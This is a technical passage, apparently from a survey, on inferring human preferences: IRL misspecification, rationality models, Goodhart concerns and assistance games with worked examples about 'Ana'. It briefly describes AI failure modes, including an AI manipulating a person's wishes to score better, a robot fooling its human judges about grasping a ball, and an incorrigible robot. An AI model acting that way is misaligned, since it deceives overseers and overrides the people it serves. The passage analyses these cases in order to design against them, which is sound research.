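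$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters. On the right, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ is from the person's real policy $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations she gets into. If she takes the better of two actions with probability 0.8 and the assumed policy gives this a probability of 0.7, $D_{KL}$ is 0.026. If the assumed policy gives it 0.75 instead, $D_{KL}$ falls to 0.007, and the limit on the error falls by almost three quarters.

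The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes someone less inclined to take an action, raising it further must not make her more inclined again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails. They also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the kind of ambiguity in the table.

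Their experiments supported the encouraging result. In grid worlds, simulated walkers underestimated how often they would slip, or cared too little about the future. In the video game Lunar Lander, ten people tried to land a spacecraft and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. In each case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the real behaviour. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The models of the ten people were also improved by mixing in more of their actual policy, so every change brought the models closer to the real behaviour.

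The mathematical results look much worse if the person could have any reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each model of human behaviour tolerates, given unlimited data. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none, but the Boltzmann model still identifies the best policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Ana's chess wouldn't meet this condition, because when she has a mate in five, her most common move is a mistake.

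With either model, even a small error about how much the person discounts the future can lead the AI to the wrong choice. Suppose Ana can eat a ready meal now, worth 8 points, or spend one step cooking and eat a step later. The AI assumes that a point one step away is worth 0.9 now, and infers from her behaviour that cooking is worth 9 points to her in total. She might hate cooking (−90) but love the result (110), since −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9. Or she might love cooking (90) but hate the result (−90), since 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9. The AI can't tell which reward function is right. If the correct discount figure is 0.8, the totals become −2 and 18, so Ana should eat the ready meal under the first reward function and cook under the second.

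A follow-up by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures how bad such errors can get. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways, and almost any two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the AI is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions affect the world, there is no guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between reward parameters, because two reward functions can have very similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite ways.

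These are worst-case results, so a single strange pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Hardly anyone would rate their feelings about dinner at plus or minus 90 points when a ready meal is worth 8. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions beforehand might restore some guarantees, provided the true one isn't excluded too. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Better human models lead to better inferences when the AI already knows roughly what a person could want, and that knowledge is partly a normative assumption.

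### Too much faith in people's choices

Errors in the rationality parameter $\beta$ do less harm. In the Boltzmann model, changing $\beta$ has the same effect as multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which doesn't change their ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the harm from a wrong value grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch does very little harm.

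With only a few observations, though, $\beta$ matters a lot. Suppose Ana prefers fruit by 1 point but takes a biscuit by mistake, and the AI initially thought she was equally likely to prefer either by that amount. If it assumes a $\beta$ of 1, the probability that she prefers fruit falls to 0.27. If it assumes a $\beta$ of 5, the probability falls to 0.007, and the AI may act on its conclusion before she can correct it. In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that overestimating people's rationality did much more damage than underestimating it, so they recommend that unsure designers guess low (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*).

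A single value of $\beta$ may not be enough. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers the comparisons used to train language models, in which people say which of two answers is better. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to Ana. When she carefully compares two answers one point apart, the log odds of her preferring the better one are 1. The log odds for the best against the worst should then be 2. But if she only skims that pair, they might be 0.5, and no set of scores fits all three comparisons. The paper proves that a single reward function can reproduce people's choices only if the log odds add up consistently around every loop of comparisons, and that uneven attention generally prevents this.

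### Learning someone's mistakes from known goals

If the AI knew what someone was trying to do, it could learn what mistakes she makes and then correct for them when inferring her other goals. Ghosal and colleagues tried this by giving seven people five reward functions to pursue. For each one, people steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. The researchers used four of the reward functions to estimate $\beta$ and then inferred the fifth. For steering, this worked better than assuming a $\beta$ of 1. It made little difference for the comparisons, which people found easy.

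In simulations, fitting $\beta$ also helped with some mistakes that aren't random, such as short-sightedness. It didn't help with optimism, where the walkers overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A value of $\beta$ that suited an optimist with one goal often didn't suit the same optimist with a different goal. So knowing someone's goals in some tasks isn't enough if the AI is wrong about the kind of mistakes she makes.

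Economists use known goals too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't determine a person's discount rate, rewards and beliefs together. But if we assume a player who is serving wants to win the game, we can use her play to work out what she believes.

The assumption isn't always safe, as Ana's chess game with her nephew shows. If the AI treated that game as a test with a known goal, it would mistake her generosity for poor play, and might then "correct" her choices elsewhere. The AI must also assume that mistakes carry over from one task to another. Hong and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Rohin Shah and others, who tried to learn people's biases from similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

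The AI could also experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that passive observation can't distinguish a biased user in one world from an unbiased user in another. If the bias depends on what the user believes, as confirmation bias does, the AI can tell the two users apart by temporarily removing the rewards and watching what the user does. This doesn't work for some fixed biases. The proof also starts from a list of possible biases, which someone still has to choose.

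*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an AI's starting assumption affects what it can learn about a person's preferences. The person in its model is still finding out what she likes, as a new user of a film service might be. If the AI assumes only that her choices get better over time, so that her average loss shrinks towards zero, it can learn which kind of film she likes best, but not by how much. This is because she would end up watching thrillers whether she found comedies slightly worse or couldn't stand them.

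If the AI assumes instead that she is becoming Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, it can use how often she watches comedies to estimate how strongly she prefers thrillers. With a $\beta$ of 1, someone who settles into watching thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% of the time likes thrillers more by about 1 point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind become accurate over time. The AI learns more here because it assumes more, but its estimate will be wrong if she watches the comedies for her children's sake.

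### How people read each other

People can work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, because their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. One reader, Veedrac, objected that simplicity might not distinguish two abstract formulas with opposite signs, but surely it could distinguish a person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones.

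Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, like Dennett's intentional stance, rather than a fact about the person. But Dennett's stance is meant to predict what someone will do, while what Armstrong calls the preference stance is meant to find out which preferences to satisfy. The theorem shows that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

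Predicting what someone will do and knowing what she wants feel like the same thing to us because of what Armstrong calls our empathy machine. People evolved similar goals and similar ways of judging one another, so we can do both by imagining ourselves in her place. This seems simple because the machinery is already in our heads, just as "Thor is angry" once seemed a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, though it is far more complicated to program. An AI without this machinery could predict people perfectly and conclude that we are all fully rational and that our every failure is deliberate, a conclusion that, in Armstrong's view, "would not be wrong."

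When several models fit a person's behaviour, the AI may be able to choose between them by also examining her internal decision process. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, we could tell them apart by checking whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it.

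This argument depends on knowing which part of the program represents her chance of winning. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so somebody would have to decide what each one stands for. Still, the argument weakens the claim that only instinct favours the ordinary reading. It would be strange to find a mechanism in a brain that estimates the chance of success and then avoids success, even if a programmer could specify one by adding two minus signs.

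If the AI does need our empathy machine, someone has to build it in or get the AI to learn it from us. Either way, the AI would also pick up our disagreements about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong describes giving the AI this empathy machine as part of the challenge, but doesn't say how to do it.

### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Armstrong and Mindermann look for assumptions that would let an AI settle on a good account of what a person wants. In his series of posts *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner suggests that the AI shouldn't settle on one. He thinks there are only better and worse models of a physical creature, not a true set of values for the AI to find, and that several models can be acceptable at once.

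He gives the example of liking to dance and liking the taste of sugar. When he says that he likes dancing, he is using a model that divides his day into large chunks, such as taking the bus or playing a computer game. When he says that he likes sugar, he is using a model of momentary sensations, such as the feel of sandpaper. Each model is good for its purpose, but they don't share a list of states, so an AI can't just add up their scores. He thinks it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar all day, and this judgement doesn't come from either model.

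Steiner uses the term meta-preferences for judgements such as which of our preferences we endorse, how to settle conflicts between them, and how we want others to model us. For example, Ana might say that eating biscuits late at night is a weakness and that nobody should treat it as what she wants. Steiner thinks the AI should learn this from her words and actions, as it learns her other preferences, and then change how it models her. He thinks this approach needs no deeper justification.

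The posts take their name from Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once someone aims at it. An AI that aims at its estimate of human values might push the world to wherever the estimate is most wrong. If there are no true values, the estimate can't be wrong, so Steiner instead warns that the AI could satisfy one model of a person in a way that is bad according to other reasonable models of her.

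### Ten models and a meal

He proposes keeping people in situations where the models broadly agree, which he calls the models' domain of validity. Newtonian mechanics has one too, since it works well until things move at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light.

Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate an unusual meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that chooses by average rating will serve it instead of an ordinary dinner that all ten rate at 7. An AI that gives more weight to the pessimistic models will serve the ordinary dinner. Steiner argues that averaging would be correct if one of the models were true and the AI didn't know which, but that caution makes sense because none of the models is true.

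The example doesn't quite require his view of values, since someone who believed in true values might also conclude that a model that gives 1,000 out of 10 is broken. But averaging can go wrong even when no score is absurd, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that Ana's real wishes are the ones she had before it met her, and gives a 1% chance that they are whatever it has persuaded her to want. If it leaves her alone, she scores 0.6 on either view. If it manipulates her into wanting something very easy to provide, she scores 1 on the unlikely view and 0.599 on the likely one. The average is 0.603, so the AI manipulates her. An AI that judges each action by its lower score leaves her alone, because 0.6 is higher than 0.599.

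Steiner wouldn't trust his own judgement in situations chosen to distort it, and would want an AI to notice and avoid them. A reader agreed that such situations are a problem, but replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies. An AI that rejects a plan whenever any one model rates it badly may therefore end up doing nothing new. Steiner gives no rule for how much disagreement between models is too much.

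Another reader proposed a practical version, in which engineers train several models from slightly different starting points and treat a situation as unsafe when the models' ratings diverge. This would be easy to try, but models that learn from the same data in the same way may make the same mistakes, so their ratings could agree even where none of the models is reliable.

### Conflicting models or conflicting preferences?

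Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked whether Steiner could drop the word "model" and just say that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict. His example was the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Byrnes prefers to save lives and prefers not to kill, and here those preferences conflict. He thinks about conflicts like this every day, whereas conflicts between models of his preferences seemed slightly odd to him.

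Steiner was happy with the rephrasing but wouldn't use it exclusively, because people with very different views of the mind talk that way. He also resisted thinking of the conflicting parts as small agents, since a thermostat has several good descriptions too, and they don't bargain with one another. He wouldn't settle the trolley problem by pushing the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. People who talk about sub-agents usually imagine a couple of dozen fairly distinct ones, while Steiner imagines something like ten thousand overlapping models.

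Byrnes answered that Steiner had missed his point. Byrnes studies how human motivation works, Steiner studies how an AI would model it, and Byrnes had only meant that the two discussions run in parallel. Steiner didn't think the parallel was very deep. Still, whether the conflicts are in the brain or only in the models may matter in practice. If they are in the brain, neuroscience could in principle list the competing preferences and an AI could start from that list, but if they are only in the models, the list depends on which models the AI considers.

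### Where would the AI start?

That choice is the weak point of Steiner's proposal. The AI is supposed to stay within situations where reasonable models agree, but the five explanations in the table disagree about an ordinary afternoon snack. If all of them counted as reasonable, Ana would have no domain of validity. Steiner favours models that treat a person as an agent and predict a lot for their size. Reversing the signs leaves a model's predictions unchanged and barely affects its size, so the AI has to exclude the reversed models on the grounds that Ana would object to them.

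To learn that, the AI has to interpret what Ana says. Suppose she tells it that she doesn't want biscuits. If it already assumes that people usually try to get what they want, it takes this as an objection. If it started from the view that Ana does the opposite of what serves her goals, it could take the same sentence as further evidence that she wants biscuits, and nothing she said could correct it. Steiner acknowledges that his proposal is self-referential in this way and that the AI's conclusions depend on its starting assumptions, and he finds some of this unavoidable. Even the decision to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution requires a starting assumption. His proposal therefore needs a few normative assumptions to begin with, and then lets people revise the rest.

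People may also give unstable answers about how they want to be modelled. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. If an AI asked Ana about biscuits at midnight and again at breakfast, it might get different answers, and it would need a meta-preference about which to trust.

Steiner calls the posts a way of thinking about what could go wrong, "not a sketch of a solution". They contain no algorithm and don't define a reasonable model. *Goodhart* lists what is missing, including how to find agent-shaped models of people inside a larger world model, how to compare preferences between models that describe the world in different terms, and how a statement such as Ana's should change the AI's model of her.

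Without an algorithm, Steiner can only judge existing methods by how far they let people express such wishes. Having people check an AI's plans works well as long as they understand the plans, but in one experiment a robot fooled its human judges into thinking it had picked up a ball by holding its hand between the ball and the camera. Limiting an AI's side effects keeps the world familiar, but gives Ana almost no way to say how she wants to be modelled. An AI that copied human reasoning would do better by this measure, because it would interpret her behaviour much as another person does. But Steiner worries that making such an AI much more capable might also make its reasoning less human.

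## How does an AI cooperate with a person it models as an agent?

In most of the methods described so far, an AI watches a person who behaves as if it weren't there. Once the AI starts helping, both have reasons to behave differently. Ana may do something slightly inconvenient to make her wishes clear, and the AI may assume this when interpreting her actions. Assistance games describe this situation mathematically.

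### One secret, one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. $\Theta$ is the set of goals the person might have, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward if her goal is $\theta$. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At the start, the person learns $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. At every step, both see the state and choose an action, then see what the other did and receive the same reward. Neither is rewarded directly for teaching or learning, but the person will teach and the robot will learn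 if that raises their shared total.

If the person ignored the robot, she would be part of its surroundings, and the robot would face an ordinary POMDP. When she also responds to the robot, the two are playing a game. Games between players with private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. An assistance game is simpler because only the person's goal, $\theta$, is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a game can be solved as the problem of a single imaginary coordinator who sees everything except the goal. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the person, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup", then learns about the goal from what she does. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is the goal, so the best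 robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

The coordinator's solution is the best the AI and the person, Ana, could do if they agreed on a plan before she learned her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program Ana to follow such a plan.

### Two staples or one of each

Suppose Ana and a robot make office supplies. Ana goes first, and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ points to Ana and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

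Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so Ana very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. A robot that expected her to ignore it would conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1 point, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 points on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

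Making two staples leads to $92(1-\theta)$ points in total and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that when a robot expects a person to act as if she were alone, doing so is not always her best response. They warn designers that experienced users will break the robot's assumptions to teach it better.

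The same effect appeared in simulations of a robot learning to navigate. A demonstrator who went straight to the best spot on the map taught the robot little beyond where that spot was, while one who also visited another good spot gave it a much better picture of the rewards. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed its teacher was moderately rational. If it assumes a perfectly rational teacher, many different reward functions predict the same path, so the teacher cannot show it which one is hers.

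### Dropping the rational human

The coordinator has too many rules to choose from. If Ana has three possible actions and six possible goals, there are 3⁶, or 729, rules for each action the robot could take. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to search through them. Ana knows her goal, and a program that is evaluating a plan for the robot knows how that plan would respond to each of her actions. It can therefore calculate what each action is worth to her under each goal:

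$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)\big)\, Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the robot's plan, the state $s$ now includes Ana's goal, and $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ is the plan's expected total reward. $Q_H$ is the value to Ana of an action, given how the robot will respond. $\pi_H$ is the human model, which turns these values into probabilities. If Ana always picks the action with the highest value, she is perfectly rational, as in the original game. But Malik and colleagues allow any human model in which Ana's choices depend on these values, including Boltzmann rationality.

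This covers noise better than it covers other limits. To model someone who looks only three moves ahead in chess, we would need to replace $Q_H$ with that player's own flawed estimates, which the update doesn't provide.

The new method solved a cooking game with three possible recipes in 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 seconds for the old one. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds.

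The solutions included behaviour that nobody had programmed. In one game, Ana wants either soup or a sandwich, and only the soup contains tomatoes. She starts with the tomatoes if she wants soup, and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes time, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would otherwise have started on the tomatoes. Preparing bread or meat might have left its inference uncertain. Researchers call a person "pedagogic" if she chooses her actions to be understood, and a robot "pragmatic" if it interprets her actions on that assumption.

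Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, measured how much teaching helps in another simulated kitchen, with four recipes. When the person was fairly rational ($\beta$ of 5), the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time if she chose actions to teach the robot her goal (pedagogic) and the robot interpreted them that way (pragmatic). They succeeded 46% of the time if she acted as if alone and the robot expected that. When she was very noisy ($\beta$ of 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, so teaching helped little.

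### Four players and four blocks

A pedagogic person thinks about a robot that is thinking about her, and this could go on forever. Level-k reasoning stops this regress by having each player respond to a simpler model of the other. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use four players. H0 is a person who acts as if alone. R1 is a robot that assumes the person is H0 and so takes her literally. H2 is a person who expects to deal with R1 and acts so that it will understand her. R3 is a robot that assumes the person is H2. Only R3 is meant for actual use, and it simulates the other three.

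Suppose Ana and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and have already stacked one block on another. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Ana places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Ana wants the low shape, but the robot assigns a probability of only 0.2 to her wanting it.

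Ana puts her block at the side. H0 would certainly do this if she wanted the low shape. If she wanted the tall shape, she could place either block first, so she would do it half the time. For a robot that takes her literally, the probability of the low shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. If $b$ is the robot's initial belief in the low shape, its belief after this move is at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

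This ceiling already holds when H0 never makes a mistake, so assuming that Ana is more rational can't raise it. The robot still thinks the tall shape is twice as likely, so it puts the last block on top. If Ana had put her block on top, the robot would have been sure that she wanted the tall shape and would have put its block at the side. It builds the tall shape whatever she does, and the same happens whenever $b$ is below one third. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible because she can't correct it.

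H2 avoids the ceiling by considering how R1 will respond. She models R1 as slightly unreliable, choosing by the Boltzmann formula with a $\beta$ of 1. If she places a block at the side, she expects R1 to place its own at the side with probability 0.34. If she places one on top, she expects R1 to place its own on top with probability 0.12. When she wants the low shape, a side block is worth 0.68 points to her and a top block −0.24. When she wants the tall shape, they are worth 1.32 and 1.76. So H2 starts at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one, whereas H0 had no preference between the two starts for the tall shape.

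R3 expects this and takes a side block as a request for the low shape. If Ana always chooses the action worth most to her, R3 becomes certain that she wants the low shape and finishes it, however unlikely it thought that shape was at first. R3 learns less from less rational people. If Ana has a $\beta$ of 5, R3's belief that she wants the low shape rises from 0.2 to 0.71, enough for it to build that shape. With a $\beta$ of 1, the belief rises only to 0.31.

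This code depends on H2 imagining that R1 makes mistakes. If she imagined R1 as perfectly reliable, she would expect it to build the tall shape after either move and would have no reason to prefer one. The more reliable she imagines R1 to be, the weaker her reason to choose the right signal becomes, and only a very precise person would still act on it.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy if every goal has its own signal and the person gives up no reward by signalling. Finding the strategy then takes about as long as planning with a known goal. The office-supplies game doesn't meet these conditions, because Ana has to give up 0.02 points to teach the robot. Other codes may work equally well. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a red or blue button to tell a robot whether to fetch a red or blue object. Pressing blue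 for red would work perfectly if both expected it. In level-k reasoning, the code is based on what someone would do alone. People could plausibly find that code natural, but this is untested.

### When people don't teach

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to take a teacher literally or to look for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. To work this out for the blocks, suppose Ana wants the low shape 20% of the time, the robot knows this, and both are perfectly rational, except that the robot may be wrong about whether she is teaching. The table gives the chance that they build the shape she wants.

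| | Ana acts as if alone | Ana acts to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes her literally | 80% | 80% |
| The robot expects her to teach | 60% | 100% |

The figure is 60% because there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 probability that Ana wants the tall shape but happens to start with the side block. When that happens, a robot that expects her to teach confidently builds the low shape. In this game, expecting her to teach helps only if she teaches more than half the time.

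Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the person and the robot share a reward, mistaking a teacher for someone who isn't teaching is never worse than the reverse mistake. With a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, a teacher does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching, since otherwise she wouldn't teach. And no robot does better than the literal one with someone who isn't teaching, because it is the best response to that person.

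They also tested both robots on data from 60 people who steered through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The literal robot worked out which colours were safe at least as well as the pragmatic robot, even when people were trying to teach, though its advantage in that case wasn't statistically significant. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. This explains part of the result, but the pragmatic robot was still ahead in simulations with that mixture of people, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

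The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' behaviour better than the literal model did, but was no better for inferring what they knew. Milli and Dragan use an example of nine observations to prove that this can happen. We can picture the observations as nine customers in a café. Three want tea, of whom two go to the tea counter and one joins the general queue. Six want coffee, of whom four go to the coffee counter and two join the queue. One model correctly predicts that a third of each group joins the queue, while another wrongly predicts that two thirds of the coffee drinkers do.

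Improving a human model can make an AI's inferences worse if another of its assumptions is wrong. Suppose an AI assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular, when in fact twice as many people want coffee. Three people join a queue, one wanting tea and two wanting coffee. With the accurate human model, the AI learns nothing about their drinks from seeing them join, so the probability it gives to the right drinks for all three is 0.5³, or 0.125. With the inaccurate model, it gives coffee a probability of two thirds for each person, so the probability for all three rises to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. The inaccurate model does better because its error partly makes up for the AI's mistake about which drink is more popular. If the AI had assumed the correct popularity, the accurate model would have done better.

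Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The table supports them in one respect, since only the robot that expects teaching ever builds the low shape. But this argument judges a robot by whether a person can make it get things right, rather than by how often it does. A visitor who uses the robot once and doesn't know the code would be better off with the literal robot. Someone who uses the pragmatic robot every day could learn the code, and would probably prefer the control. Lazarski and Fisac's results are calculations about two shapes, with no human participants, so they don't show how easily people would learn the code. Ana would usually just say which shape she wanted, so these games matter most when she can't or doesn't.

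### Learning a code together

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study whether two players can work out a code by playing repeatedly. In each round $t$, the person has a preference $\theta_t$, which may differ from the last one. She acts, the assistant responds after seeing only her action, and both see the reward $r_t$. The researchers measure the players' success by comparing their total with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight:

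$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big) \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The factor $1 - 1/e$ is about 0.63, so if the best pair would have averaged 10 points a round, the players are guaranteed to eventually average at least about 6.3. Making any shortfall below that level ten times smaller takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the players agree beforehand on how the person will announce a change of policy.

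The best code is hard to find because there are so many possible codes. If the person has one of ten possible preferences, and she and the assistant can each take five actions, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that pairs each action the person can take with a response. She then picks the item that best fits her preferences. A new item adds less to a menu that already has good options, so fast methods for problems with diminishing returns can be used. These methods guarantee about 63% of the best possible value, and the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

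The assistant can learn by trial and error, without a human model, because it sees the reward in every round. Outside the game, an AI would have to judge from Ana's behaviour how pleased she was, which brings back the problem of inferring what she wants. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm that plans for both players and rarely changes policy, so that the assistant can keep up. And her preferences can't depend on the assistant's earlier actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what she wants.

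### What if she doesn't know her own reward function?

In all these games, the person knows $\theta$ when she acts. Armstrong objects in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* that real people don't know their own reward function, and that assuming they do could be disastrous. Suppose an AI asks someone what she really wants. She says money, and says yes when it asks whether she is sure. An AI that assumes she knows her reward function has nothing left to ask, so it starts maximising her money.

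Armstrong thinks a person has a collection of partial models, each of which gives her clear preferences in ordinary situations. Her true reward function would come from somehow combining them. An AI that believed this would ask her about cases where money no longer brings the things that usually go with it, such as whether she would still want money if she couldn't buy anything and everyone despised her. Armstrong accepts that combining her models might fail, but the AI would at least have investigated further.

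Parts of the game still apply despite this objection. Ana and the AI can still act in the same world for her benefit, and she can still signal what she does know, such as which shape she wants to build. But the proof that the game is a POMDP relied on $\theta$ having a fixed value that one player could see, and Malik and colleagues used her knowledge of it to calculate what her actions were worth to her. We could let Ana discover $\theta$ gradually, like the film viewer in the previous section, but then her current opinion about it would also be hidden from the AI, and the game would presumably be harder to solve. The AI would also need a way to decide what counts as her true reward function when her partial models disagree. Until then, the AI should treat her certainty as evidence about one of those models and keep inquiring.

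### What makes the AI a helper?

A robot that watches Ana in the mornings can infer that she wants coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the fixed objective of maximising her reward, so it makes coffee for her. If it instead adopted her reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

A model of the human doesn't by itself make a robot cooperate. Suppose one block is missing from a shape and Ana is reaching for it. If she and the robot share a reward, it doesn't matter who places the block, so the robot can let her do it. If the robot instead earns points only for blocks it places itself, its best response is to get there first or obstruct her, even though it has the same model of Ana, infers the same goal and predicts the same arm movement. A more accurate model of her would make it better at competing with her.

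A shared reward isn't enough either. The literal robot in the block game had the same reward as Ana and still built the wrong shape, because it was wrong about what she wanted and she couldn't correct it.

### Preserving people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that doesn't require the AI to know what Ana wants. The AI tries to maintain and increase people's power, which they define as the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. For one person in state $s$, it is

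$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^2$$

where $C_g(s)$ is the probability that she would reach goal $g$ if she wanted it, reduced for any delay. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. If Ana can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1 + 1, and she has one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, the sum is 4 × 0.25, and she has zero bits.

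Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people using a formula that gives the most weight to those with the least power. At one setting they suggest, if two people each have one bit of power, no gain to one can make up for the other losing her bit.

The AI still needs a model of the human, because $C_g$ depends on how well Ana would pursue each goal. In Heitzig and Potham's example, she sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a $\beta$ that depends on the state. The AI therefore has a reason to prefer states in which she decides well. Suppose Ana has four options, each of which achieves a different goal, and no relevant habits. If she is tired and her $\beta$ is 1, she picks the option she wants with probability 0.48, and her power is −0.15 bits. If she is rested and her $\beta$ is 3, the probability is 0.87 and her power is 1.6 bits. An AI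 with this objective would prefer to ask her when she is rested.

Modelling her limits also stops the AI from offering too many options. The best number of options is about $e^\beta - 1$, which is six when $\beta$ is 2 and 19 when it is 3. If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%, the AI should ask her to confirm each order once, which raises $C_g$ from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the extra delay and the risk that she fails to confirm an order she meant.

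An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), uses a deliberately unrealistic human model. It assumes that Ana expects the AI to take whichever action is worst for her, unless the AI has committed not to take it. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption because it rewards the AI for making binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly, that let her plan with confidence. The AI then uses its own actual policy to estimate what she would achieve. Because the human model is partly meant to shape the AI's behaviour, a more accurate one might make the AI less helpful.

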